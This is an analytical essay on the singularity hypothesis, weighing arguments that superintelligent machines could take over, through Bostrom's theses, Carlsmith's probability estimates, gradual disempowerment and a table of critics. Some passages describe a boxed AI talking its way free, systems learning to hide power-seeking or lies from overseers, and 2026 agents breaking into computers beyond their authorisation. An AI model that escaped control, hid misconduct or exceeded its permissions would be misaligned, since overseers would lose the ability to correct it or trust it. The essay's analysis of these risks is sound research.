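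These examples show that a more able species can ruin a less able one without malice. They are weaker evidence that a species becomes more indifferent as its advantage grows. The gap in intelligence between people and whales has not shrunk in the past two centuries, but most countries have gone from hunting whales to protecting them because people's values changed. A machine's treatment of us would presumably depend on its goals in the same way.

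Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that after an "explosion" machines would handle all the problems of science and technology, which could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He added, "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." His more famous claim about the last invention applies only "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell us how to control it.

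Good's condition is odd because we would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. We can trust its advice only if it is already docile, in which case we have already solved much of the problem. Good thought it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. He recalled a story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. The story also raises a problem for the intelligence explosion, since a system that wants its own goals to prevail has a reason not to build a more powerful successor until it knows how to control it.

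Muehlhauser (2012) quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing thought that machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another talk from that year, in which Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that even then we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

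Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, proposed surrounding superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and using only their results. Vinge doubted that people could keep such a machine confined. He asked his readers to imagine a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly. Each minute for the masters would give the prisoner almost two years to think, and sooner or later the prisoner would offer some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

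But the thought experiment assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. A human prisoner would, while a machine would try to escape only if its goals gave it a reason to. Much of the modern argument that machines would take over is meant to show that their goals would give them such a reason.

### The case for a takeover

Written out in full, the argument from superintelligence to the loss of control has five premises:

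1. Intelligence and goals vary independently, so a superintelligence need not share our values.
2. Nearly any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
3. Engineers find it hard to give a system the goals they intend.
4. People will put such systems to work with real power anyway.
5. People will fail to stop them in time.

Writers often leave out the fifth premise, although it makes the difference between an accident and a catastrophe.

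Bostrom (2012) set out and named the first two. His *orthogonality thesis* is that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant machine could have a foolish or terrible final goal. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same few things are useful for almost any purpose.

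Some people reject orthogonality because they think a sufficiently intelligent mind would see what is morally right and act on it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. As it becomes more intelligent, it will get better at losing, and it won't discover that it ought to win. A critic could answer that a superintelligence, unlike a chess program, might ask itself what to want. But people who ask this have reached very different answers, and some intelligent people have committed atrocities.

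Carlsmith credits Chalmers with a better objection, that some combinations of intelligence and goals may be far more common than others even if all are possible. Systems that learn from human writing and human approval are hardly a random sample of possible minds. The premise is probably still true, but it only implies that a superintelligence with terrible goals could exist, and the other premises have to show that one is likely.

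### Would most goals lead a machine to seek power?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summed up this premise in its best-known slogan, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown and try to acquire resources unless its designers took great care. Eden notes that this argument assumes, among other things, that the system improves itself and acts to maximise a measure of success.

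A small calculation shows why the idea is plausible. Suppose a system can reach ten outcomes, one of which is immediate shutdown and nine of which require it to stay on. If its goal ranks the ten at random, there is a 90% chance that the best outcome requires staying on. With a thousand outcomes, only one of which is shutdown, the chance is 99.9%.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version in 2021. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), they define the "power" of a situation as its average value across a wide range of goals. They show that the best strategies for random goals tend to lead to high-power situations. In the example, if each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, staying on is worth 0.9 on average and shutdown 0.5.

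This result is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody trains AI systems by choosing goals at random, and all nine outcomes in the example could be harmless to people. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also separates two claims that Bostrom treated as one: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. A billion dollars would help most people do what they most want, but few organise their lives around getting it, because trying would require sacrifices.

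Even an agent that pursues power may not pursue enough of it to endanger everyone. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that neither the leading informal defence nor the theorems establish a version of the thesis strong enough for the argument. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a similar objection, that a state may want power without wanting to obliterate all its rivals. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states have much to lose by trying to conquer rivals of similar strength and have often been less restrained towards much weaker peoples.

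Other philosophers have tested Bostrom's list item by item. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even an agent with random desires would be biased towards choices that leave less up to chance, preserve its desires and keep its options open, but not towards the other items. He thinks these results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the preservation of goals, arguing roughly that an agent that drops a goal has not failed to take the means to it, because by then it no longer has the goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that neither of two standard accounts of what it takes to "promote" a goal gives Bostrom what he needs.

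*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers the most useful result for judging a singularity. It finds some truth in the thesis that power is useful for a wide range of goals, and concludes that the thesis predicts behaviour better the more we expect agents to have opportunities for absolute or near-absolute power. In ordinary situations, we often can't say which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goal. A law degree is more useful than a fishing boat to someone who wants to change the law, but less useful to someone who wants to eat fish. Control of everything would include both, so it would serve either goal.

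The critics have a strong case against using the premise to predict what today's systems will do, but a weaker one against applying it to superintelligence. A mind far better than ours at strategy, science and persuasion is the most likely kind to be able to gain near-absolute power. It would still need a goal that benefits from that much power. A system that wanted only one cup of coffee might not have such a goal, but a system with many goals would need only one that can never be fully satisfied.

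### Can engineers give machines the right goals?

Developers build a modern AI system by searching for one that does well on a test they can measure, rather than by writing its goals line by line. Carlsmith points out that this gives them no direct control over its objectives. A system penalised for lying may learn only to avoid lies that people would detect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that a system that often gains by seeking power may likewise learn to do it discreetly or where nobody is looking.

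Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares take this much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI systems rather than design them, and that the resulting preferences will be strange. Humans evolved a taste for sweet food because sugar provided energy, then invented sweeteners that provide none. Similarly, a system that behaved well in training might pursue something quite different once it could reshape the world. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone out of indifference.

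The comparison with evolution is a good reason to expect surprises, but a poor guide to how large they will be. Evolution worked without goals or any inspection of its results, but Carlsmith notes that people can control many aspects of how they build and empower new agents. He finds it plausible that training strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot, and puts the chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones at only 40%.

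The core hypothesis makes this premise harder to dismiss. If machines design their successors, every generation has to pass on the goals that humans intended. Suppose that each does so with a probability of 95%. After twenty generations, the chance that the goals are intact is about 36%, and even at 99% it is only 82%. These figures are invented, and the errors might not be independent. A machine that shared our goals would take great care to build successors that shared them too, but a machine with harmful goals could preserve those in the same way.

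### Would people put them in charge?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the best reasons for doubting the fourth premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control throughout. Organisations don't give important decisions to a system until it has proved itself in work where mistakes do little harm, and one that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to be dangerous would fail long before anyone gave it power.

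This is a strong reply to stories about a brilliant machine that follows orders with absurd literalness, but it is weaker against a machine that understands its testers perfectly. Carlsmith compares such systems to chimpanzees that scientists have made cleverer than people. The chimpanzees design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them, but they would seize power if they got the chance. Anyone who refuses their help loses to someone who accepts it. People would let them out of the laboratory because they had performed so well there.

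Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that regulators and courts would still impose limits, and Carlsmith partly agrees. Drug companies also compete to be first, but law and liability have kept that competition from steadily eroding safety. However, Narayanan and Kapoor are confident partly because they doubt that machines will ever vastly outperform people at tasks such as persuasion. Doubting the core hypothesis cannot show that people would stay in control if it were true.

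The number of developers matters as well. If each of twenty developers had a 2% chance of losing control of such a system, and the risks were unrelated, the chance of at least one doing so would be about a third. One loss of control need not lead to machine domination, since the other nineteen and their machines could help contain the system.

### Multiplying the premises

In a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith examined whether, by 2070, AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's prospects. He assigned a probability to each premise in his version of the argument, assuming that all the earlier premises hold.

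| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that plan, understand power, and beat the best humans at some tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
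| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps, as with the bridging premises earlier, gives the conclusion only about a one in twenty chance, even though four of the steps are more likely than not. The result is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

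In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without revising the individual figures. Faster progress in AI would be enough to explain a change of that size, since treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the other four unchanged gives 9.9%.

Breaking an argument into steps may also make the final estimate too low, because people are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, and each extra step lowers the product. In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, the reviewer objects that Carlsmith lists the steps that lead to a catastrophe, when he could list the steps needed to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. There would be many of those too, and all of them would have to succeed. Carlsmith tried to check for this bias by rewording his premises in positive terms and by using only three of them, and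 both versions still came to about 5%. He concedes that this was a weak test, because he was by then used to his first answers. He also calls 5% a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

Carlsmith's six premises do not include an intelligence explosion. He lists several dramatic ways in which AI might advance, including a very fast rise, AI-driven feedback loops and a system that improves itself, and says that he assumes none of them. His systems do not have to be superintelligent either, because they need to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring power. People could therefore lose control of machines even if the core hypothesis is false. An explosion would make the fifth premise more likely, though, by giving people less time to notice failures and respond.

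### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) acted outside their authorisation. Years earlier, Carlsmith had called such events warning shots. He wrote that if early agents break out of contained environments or gain access to resources without permission, that is important evidence about how well the methods that produced them work.

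By that standard, the incidents are evidence against the view that the developers control their systems' goals. They also illustrate instrumental convergence on a small scale. When an agent breaks into someone else's computer to complete a task, the access is a means to an end, and many different tasks could have led it to do the same.

These cases are much weaker evidence about domination. An agent can go too far in pursuing an assigned task without having lasting goals of its own, and getting into one company's systems is far easier than overpowering every government. People also found out about them and could respond. But a drop in incidents would not necessarily be good news, because Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which misconduct people will catch. Incidents could stop because the problem had been solved or because the systems had learned to wait until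 they would not be caught.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no machine ever sought power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work. A government that depends on taxes from workers needs them to be healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it could depend on taxes from AI companies instead, it would have less reason to care about workers' welfare. In 1993 Vinge repeated a similar remark that Drexler had made about nanotechnology, that governments might decide they no longer need citizens.

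Each system would also weaken the defences of the others. A company that lets AI make its decisions outcompetes a cautious one, then spends some of its profits influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to hand more decisions to AI. Aligning every AI with its owner would not help much, because each AI could do exactly what its owner wanted while people as a whole lost influence.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but machines make most of the decisions and control a growing share of the economy. This could happen in Restrepo's world, where wages hold up but workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Only the second is obviously a disaster for the people living through it, but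 Kulveit and colleagues would count the first as an enormous loss too, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own goals.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios hardly resist. In the scenarios, feedback always makes matters worse, although real societies are full of conflict and people who lose their jobs or status tend to organise. Carlsmith gives examples of technologies that people have held back, such as human cloning and, after several accidents, nuclear power. Kulveit and colleagues considered this objection and replied that states and companies would use AI to shape opinion, making coordination harder. The dispute may come down to timing. Strikes and votes are most effective while employers and governments still depend on people, so early resistance has a much better chance than resistance that waits until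 the harm is plain.

Jedlička's alternative is a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological one. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe that it is about to. In the same way, governments that believe superintelligence is near might fight over it, or movements might form to stop it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) likewise argues that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to get there first. Such an upheaval could happen even if the core hypothesis is false, because it requires only that people believe something like it.

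### How closely the fear follows from the hypothesis

The hypothesis does not entail machine domination in any of the three forms. In one coherent scenario, the improved minds are enhanced people, and no machine has the power to rule anyone. Those people might form the sinister elite that Vinge worried about, but that would be domination by humans. In another scenario, engineers give machines the aim of serving human beings, and each generation of machines passes that aim to the next.

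A takeover by indifferent superintelligence is *conditional*. It would happen only if the new minds were machines with goals that conflict with ours, people gave them the means to act, and attempts to correct them failed. An uprising would require all this and hatred or resentment as well, so it cannot be more probable than a takeover of some kind. Nobody has given a good reason to expect the hatred. The gradual handover is *independent* of a singularity, because it involves machines that replace people in most kinds of work, and human researchers could build those without a self-improvement loop.

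The fear of machine domination is tied more closely to the hypothesis than the hopes for immortality and the end of money are. If the hypothesis is true, humans can no longer rely on superior ability to stay in control, which removes the main barrier to domination. The hypothesis gives the two hopes much less support. Even if it is true, medicine might still be unable to stop ageing, and original paintings and seaside plots would be as scarce as before. A takeover still depends on other premises, mostly about the new minds and the people who build them.

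A singularity would also make several of those premises more likely to be true by putting near-absolute power within reach, leaving people less time to correct mistakes, and adding handovers at which goals could go wrong. A takeover could begin with one developer's failure, whereas the hopes depend on many people succeeding, from the biologists who find a treatment to the governments that pay for it.

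None of this makes domination probable. The same minds could help people check one another's machines, and the crucial third premise is still unsettled. Carlsmith's 40% and the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares are judgments about systems that nobody has built yet. Unlike whether ageing can be stopped, whether machines come to dominate depends partly on the people who build them.

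## Why critics aim at the consequences, and when that is fair

Immortality, machine rule and the end of money all depend on extra premises that many people doubt, so they are easier to attack than the core hypothesis. Eden accuses critics of choosing these easier targets. He writes that they "often attack the plot of films", and that some have attributed those plots to authors who had carefully distanced themselves from such stories. In 2007 Yudkowsky complained about people who mash the three schools he distinguished into "Singularity paste". He was more annoyed by people who missed all three ideas and came away with apocalyptism, the vague impression that some cranks expect something huge.

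### How good is the evidence for the charge?

Eden supports the claim about misattributed plots with a footnote citing two journalists' articles, by Carole Cadwalladr in the Guardian (2014) and Rupert Goodwins in Ars Technica (2015). He also uses both articles as examples of a different mistake, confusing superintelligent machines with enhanced people. They may show that this confusion happens, but not that it is common.

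Other examples are easy to find. *Singularity Watch*, a post on the website of the religious magazine First Things, jokingly explains the singularity as the moment "when AI surpasses human intelligence, Skynet becomes self-aware" and tiny robots give a well-known blogger the body of a television gladiator. A newcomer would think Skynet was part of the definition.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count, and most critics in the volume Eden edited don't fit his description. Chaisson disputes whether superintelligence would be a break in history. Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors note that people now associate the singularity with a group of events, including life outside a biological body, but they examine only the prediction of smarter machines. Researchers outside the volume also doubt the argument itself. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017, half of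 the machine-learning researchers who answered thought it unlikely or quite unlikely that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

### Fifteen criticisms and their targets

Critics can attack a premise of the hypothesis, a predicted date, a consequence, or the people who believe in it. Several well-known criticisms come from a special issue on the singularity that the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published in June 2008. Glenn Zorpette wrote its opening editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*. The psychologist Steven Pinker contributed a short comment, and Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, gave a philosopher's objections. The science journalist John Horgan also wrote for the issue, and Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, stands by what he said then. Also in 2008, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *The Singularity Is Far* after reading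 Kurzweil's book.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, published *One Half a Manifesto* in 2000, and the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has criticised Kurzweil's graphs since the early 2000s. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk to programmers in Zagreb, published on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). The AI researcher François Chollet wrote *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in 2017, and the novelist Ted Chiang wrote *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* for the New Yorker in 2021.

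The most recent critics write mainly about power and money. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in 2024. Two books followed in 2025: *More Everything Forever* by the astrophysicist Adam Becker, and *The AI Con* by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna.

| Critic | Criticism | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Lanier | Computers get faster, but software stays brittle, so faster chips won't lead to machines that improve themselves | Premise |
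| Modis | Kurzweil's exponential curves are the early part of curves that will level off | Premise |
| Nordmann | The story depends on extending exponential growth to its logical conclusion | Premise |
| Pinker | Processing power doesn't solve problems by itself, and being able to imagine a future is no evidence for it | Premise |
| Bringsjord and co-authors | Neither logic nor observation supports belief in the singularity, so believers rely on faith | Premise |
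| Chollet | Science already improves its own tools, and it has not exploded | Premise |
| Chiang | A program that improves itself may gain once and then stop | Premise |
| *The Singularity Is Far* | Superintelligence, uploading and eternal life are possible within a century, but less likely than many people suppose | Date |
| IEEE Spectrum | People now alive won't escape death by uploading their minds | Consequence |
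| Davis | A large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power | Consequence |
| Becker | Superintelligence, immortality and space colonies are neither feasible nor desirable in the way their promoters claim | Consequence |
| Horgan | The singularity is a fantasy that distracts engineers from the world's problems | Believers |
| Cegłowski | Belief in superintelligence is a form of religion that makes clever people useless for practical work | Believers |
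| Gebru and Torres | The ideals behind the race to build general AI descend from eugenics | Believers |
| Bender and Hanna | Promises and warnings about superintelligence are both hype that helps companies sell AI | Believers |

Nearly half of these criticisms are mainly about a premise, but the table isn't a representative sample, because famous and long critiques are more likely than newspaper columns to address the premises. The count also includes Modis, Nordmann and Pinker, who doubt that a long trend in computing will carry us to the singularity. That is a premise of Kurzweil's version but not of Good's argument.

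Modis has a strong case against the use of trends. Growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-shaped logistic curve, where the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been used up. At 10% of the ceiling, that rate is still 90% of what it was at the start, so the early part of the curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. Modis wrote in 2021 that an exponential trend implied five new milestones on the scale of DNA or the transistor in the previous twenty years, and he found none. But what counts as a milestone is subjective, and machines could still far surpass us on a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling.

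Chollet and Chiang do address Good's argument. Chollet argues that civilisation already improves itself, since each generation of scientists builds better tools for the next, yet scientific progress has been roughly steady while the number of researchers has grown enormously. One reply, suggested by the growth equation, is that better software could multiply the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, whereas better microscopes don't multiply the number of biologists.

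Chiang uses the example of a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a machine. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and since it is a program too, it can process its own code to produce a faster version of itself. But the new version uses the same techniques, so repeating the process gains nothing. A program doesn't keep improving merely because it can work on itself. Defenders of the singularity hypothesis must show that machines can discover new techniques and keep discovering them.

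The same critic can attack different targets at different times. Pinker has also argued against machine takeover. In a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he writes that such scenarios confuse intelligence with a will to power, two traits that happen to occur together in people. This argument works against the uprisings in films but not against instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a love of power. When he debated AI with Aaronson in 2022, one of their main disagreements was whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. That objection is much deeper, because if the idea is incoherent, the core hypothesis has no clear end point.

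Davis's review shows how both complaints can be fair at once. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply, objects that he attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom makes, such as that an intelligent machine would be easy to build or could become all-powerful. It also calls his review one of the more substantive critiques of the institute's assumptions. Davis did exaggerate Bostrom's position, but he also identified a premise that the case for machine domination needs.

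### Why the consequences attract criticism

Advocates have long promoted the hypothesis and its consequences together. Myers (2009), in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence*, reported on that year's Singularity Summit in New York, which drew more than 800 people. A $498 weekend ticket covered talks by Kurzweil, by Chalmers and by de Grey, who spoke about ageing. A critic who attended might understandably have mistaken the defeat of ageing for part of the theory. In a Gizmodo discussion, one participant complained that people invoke the singularity as the answer to bad health, climate change and poverty.

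The core claim also changes from one author to the next, while the hopes and fears stay much the same. In the interview *Kurzweil, Ray*, Kurzweil describes the singularity as an amplification of human intelligence "through our merger with the non-biological form we're creating". He expects this merger to multiply our intelligence a billionfold by 2045, according to the 2025 profile *Machines of Loving Grace*. Yudkowsky rejects nearly all of this. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told Horgan that the first superhuman minds are unlikely to come from merging with machines, and that we can't use a graph to predict when AI will start to improve itself.

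Horgan admits that he made this mistake himself when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008. The interview went badly because he assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. Anyone could have been similarly confused in the years before or after. Eden reports that by 2009 his inquiry had stalled because nobody could say which arguments the critics were attacking.

Yudkowsky told Horgan that "singularity" had become a "suitcase word", packed with incompatible meanings, and that he had stopped using it. His wife Brienne also told Horgan that she confidently forecast an intelligence explosion but was less sure of the other claims the word covers. She compared this to her view of driverless lorries. She was confident that they would come, but if somebody coined the word "robotruckism" for a set of technical, economic and social claims about them, she would hesitate to call herself a believer.

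Consequences are also much easier to judge. Everyone has thought about death, but few people have an opinion on whether λ exceeds β, and the companies with the best data keep most of it private. LeCun's reply to Musk used the example of driving, which any reader can check. Zorpette asked in his editorial why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely. He answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." He went on to mention weak extrapolations and a poor grasp of neuroscience, but nobody could begin a criticism of the growth equation by saying that we all know it's wrong.

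Zorpette called the conscious machine central to all versions of the singularity, and he gave several of the issue's articles to people who study how the brain produces experience. They agreed that we know almost nothing about how it does so. That is a serious problem for uploading, but not for Good, whose ultraintelligent machine did not need to feel anything.

The remaining cause is that people now use the promised consequences to justify spending money. Horgan treated the singularity as a joke when he debated Kurzweil on stage in 2008, but he now takes it seriously because of ChatGPT and because President Trump listens to the billionaires who promote it. He quotes Altman as saying that once we have a really powerful superintelligence, "addressing climate change will not be particularly difficult". Horgan objects that the data centres needed to reach superintelligence consume energy and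 water and pollute the air in the meantime. He can make this point without refuting the core hypothesis, because Altman's claim also assumes that the machines will find a remedy and that governments will pay for it.

### The rapture of the nerds

Some evangelical Christians believe in the rapture, when the faithful will rise to heaven before the world's final troubles. The novelist Ken MacLeod had a character apply the idea to nerds in *The Cassini Division* (1998), and people have made the joke about the singularity ever since. Cory Doctorow, who later co-wrote the novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, opened an interview with Kurzweil by wondering whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one (the full conversation is in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*). Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative"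 and stresses that Vinge wrote novels.

Cegłowski states the comparison most bluntly. He says that belief in superintelligence "is a form of religion" and that people are right to call it the "nerd Apocalypse", lines that Bjarnason (2023) quotes in *Superintelligence* as still accurate. As an argument, the comparison has three steps. First, belief in the singularity resembles belief in a religious apocalypse. Second, people believe in an apocalypse because it meets an emotional need, whatever the evidence. Third, the singularity therefore won't happen, or at least we have no reason to expect it.

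The last step is an example of the *genetic fallacy*, judging whether a claim is true by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but benzene does have a ring. Some of the scholars who find the most religion in the singularity avoid the fallacy. Bringsjord and his co-authors conclude that believers hold their view on faith, but add that this does not show the singularity won't happen. Proudfoot makes the same concession in a note to her chapter on software immortals.

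Yudkowsky accused Horgan of committing the fallacy. When Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that whether an AI that works on itself would set off a cascade of improvements or fizzle out depends on facts about algorithms. Some people would be escapist in either case, so finding an escapist is almost no evidence either way. He compared this to a belief in goblins in the closet, which we should reject because someone has looked in the closet, not because the believers are foolish.

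He is right about arguments but slightly overstates his case, because we also rely on people's word. Suppose a reader gives the core hypothesis a 30% chance and then hears a respected inventor predict it. If such an inventor would make the prediction 80% of the time when the hypothesis was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the prediction should raise her estimate to about 63%. Now suppose she learns that he longs to live forever and would have made the prediction 80% of the time whether or not the hypothesis was true. His prediction is then no evidence for the hypothesis, and her estimate should go back to 30%.

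A person's motive can be a reason to ignore their testimony, but it is no reason to think their claim less likely than it was before they spoke. Good's argument hardly depends on testimony, because anyone can inspect its premises. Kurzweil's dates depend on it somewhat more, since few readers can check his graphs. Motives may also bias estimates of things no one has measured, such as the returns to research, and a critic may reasonably ask for those estimates to come from someone with less at stake.

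The comparison with religion is also looser than the joke suggests. Cannon (2011), who holds religious views himself, agrees with another writer in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* that the singularity is not in itself a religion and is compatible with religious views. Geraci and Robinson describe theologians and scholars of religion, among them Noreen Herzfeld, who think the promised posthuman life conflicts with what Christianity or Judaism promises. The strongest evidence for the comparison concerns the believers' habits. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a study of thought experiments about superintelligence, finds that communities openly opposed to religion keep returning to religious stories and themes, which it treats as "implicit religion". This finding is about communities, and Yudkowsky's reply to Horgan applies to it unchanged.

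### Do forecasters choose convenient dates?

People can test one version of the charge of wishful thinking. Zorpette noticed that the believers predict fabulous advances "in a period so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". He wrote that a conscious computer four hundred years from now would excite nobody who is obsessed with their own mortality.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, had made this a general claim in 2007. He defined the *Maes-Garreau point* as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, and proposed that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just before it. He named it after the journalist Joel Garreau and the MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates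 closely matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. They took 95 published predictions that gave a date for human-level AI and compared each date with an estimate of when the predictor would die. Only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, about as many as chance would produce if the predictions were spread evenly over eighty years. However, more than a third of the predictors put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing.

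This is good evidence against Kelly's claim as it applies to AI. It is weaker evidence about immortality, because Maes had looked at uploading, where a predictor who dies too early misses the benefit. Kurzweil's dates show the difference. He was born in 1948 and will be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity. That is too late for someone who expects an ordinary lifespan. He will be 84 in 2032, his date for longevity escape velocity, which is the kind of date Kelly described, though a single case isn't enough to establish a law.

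Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation for the fears. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone, himself included, if companies build it with present methods. A critic can answer that fear has its own rewards, such as feeling like one of the few people who can save the world. That may be true of some people, but if hope and fear both count as evidence of a hidden motive, no attitude to the hypothesis could count as evidence against one, and the charge can't be tested.

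### When a consequence is a fair target

A criticism of a consequence counts against the core hypothesis when the hypothesis entails that consequence. The hypothesis doesn't entail any of the three popular expectations, but it does entail that people with unimproved minds will no longer be the best problem-solvers. Bringsjord and his co-authors describe one way machines might fail to surpass us. If human minds can compute things that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot, and AI runs on ordinary computers, then AI will never match us. Michael Anissimov replied that decades of cognitive science suggest the brain can be understood as a Turing machine with a great many parts working at once. His position seems stronger, since Bringsjord and his co-authors offered their case only as a possibility. But if somebody proved it, Good's route would be impossible, and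 only enhanced people could make the hypothesis true.

More often, a consequence is a fair target because the advocate asserts it. Kurzweil included the transformation of death in his definition, so a critic who shows that people now alive will not live indefinitely has refuted something he says. Zorpette was careful to name Kurzweil as the leading spokesman for the "life-everlasting version" and to acknowledge that other versions leave out everlasting life. Criticism about living indefinitely would be irrelevant to Brienne Yudkowsky. Musk likewise invites criticism about land and paintings when he says that money won't matter, but that criticism would not apply to Good.

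A mistaken forecast can also cast doubt on a forecaster's other predictions if the same method produced them. Kurzweil uses his "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technology, to predict both machine intelligence and radical medical progress. If the law fails for medicine, we have less reason to trust it for machine intelligence. That failure wouldn't be a reason to doubt Good, who didn't use the law. A critic can therefore cite Kurzweil's record without committing the genetic fallacy, because the criticism is about how he reaches his conclusions, not why he wants them to be true.

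Finally, people often have to act on a consequence long before anyone can test the hypothesis. Cegłowski's most serious complaint, in the passage that Boing Boing (2016) reprinted, is that someone committed to superintelligence must rank AI research above malaria, war and starving children, because the stakes include trillions of possible future beings. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives would save a thousand lives on average, so by that measure it is better than the certainty of saving nine hundred. A person can find this reasoning alarming whatever the chance of a singularity. Boucher reproduces the talk's synopsis, in which Cegłowski describes such ideas as a hazard that "preferentially infects smart people".

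MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) discusses these broader implications first and whether the core idea is right in a separate part, which is sensible because the two questions need different evidence. Yudkowsky addressed the worry about priorities by telling Horgan that there is a conceivable world in which his institute's work was never needed and the money should have gone to mosquito nets, and another in which the children saved by the nets die because nobody learned to control AI. He thinks the second is more probable, so his answer doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. Anyone who disagrees has to argue about the probability of machine domination, which depends on the bridging premises as well as the hypothesis.

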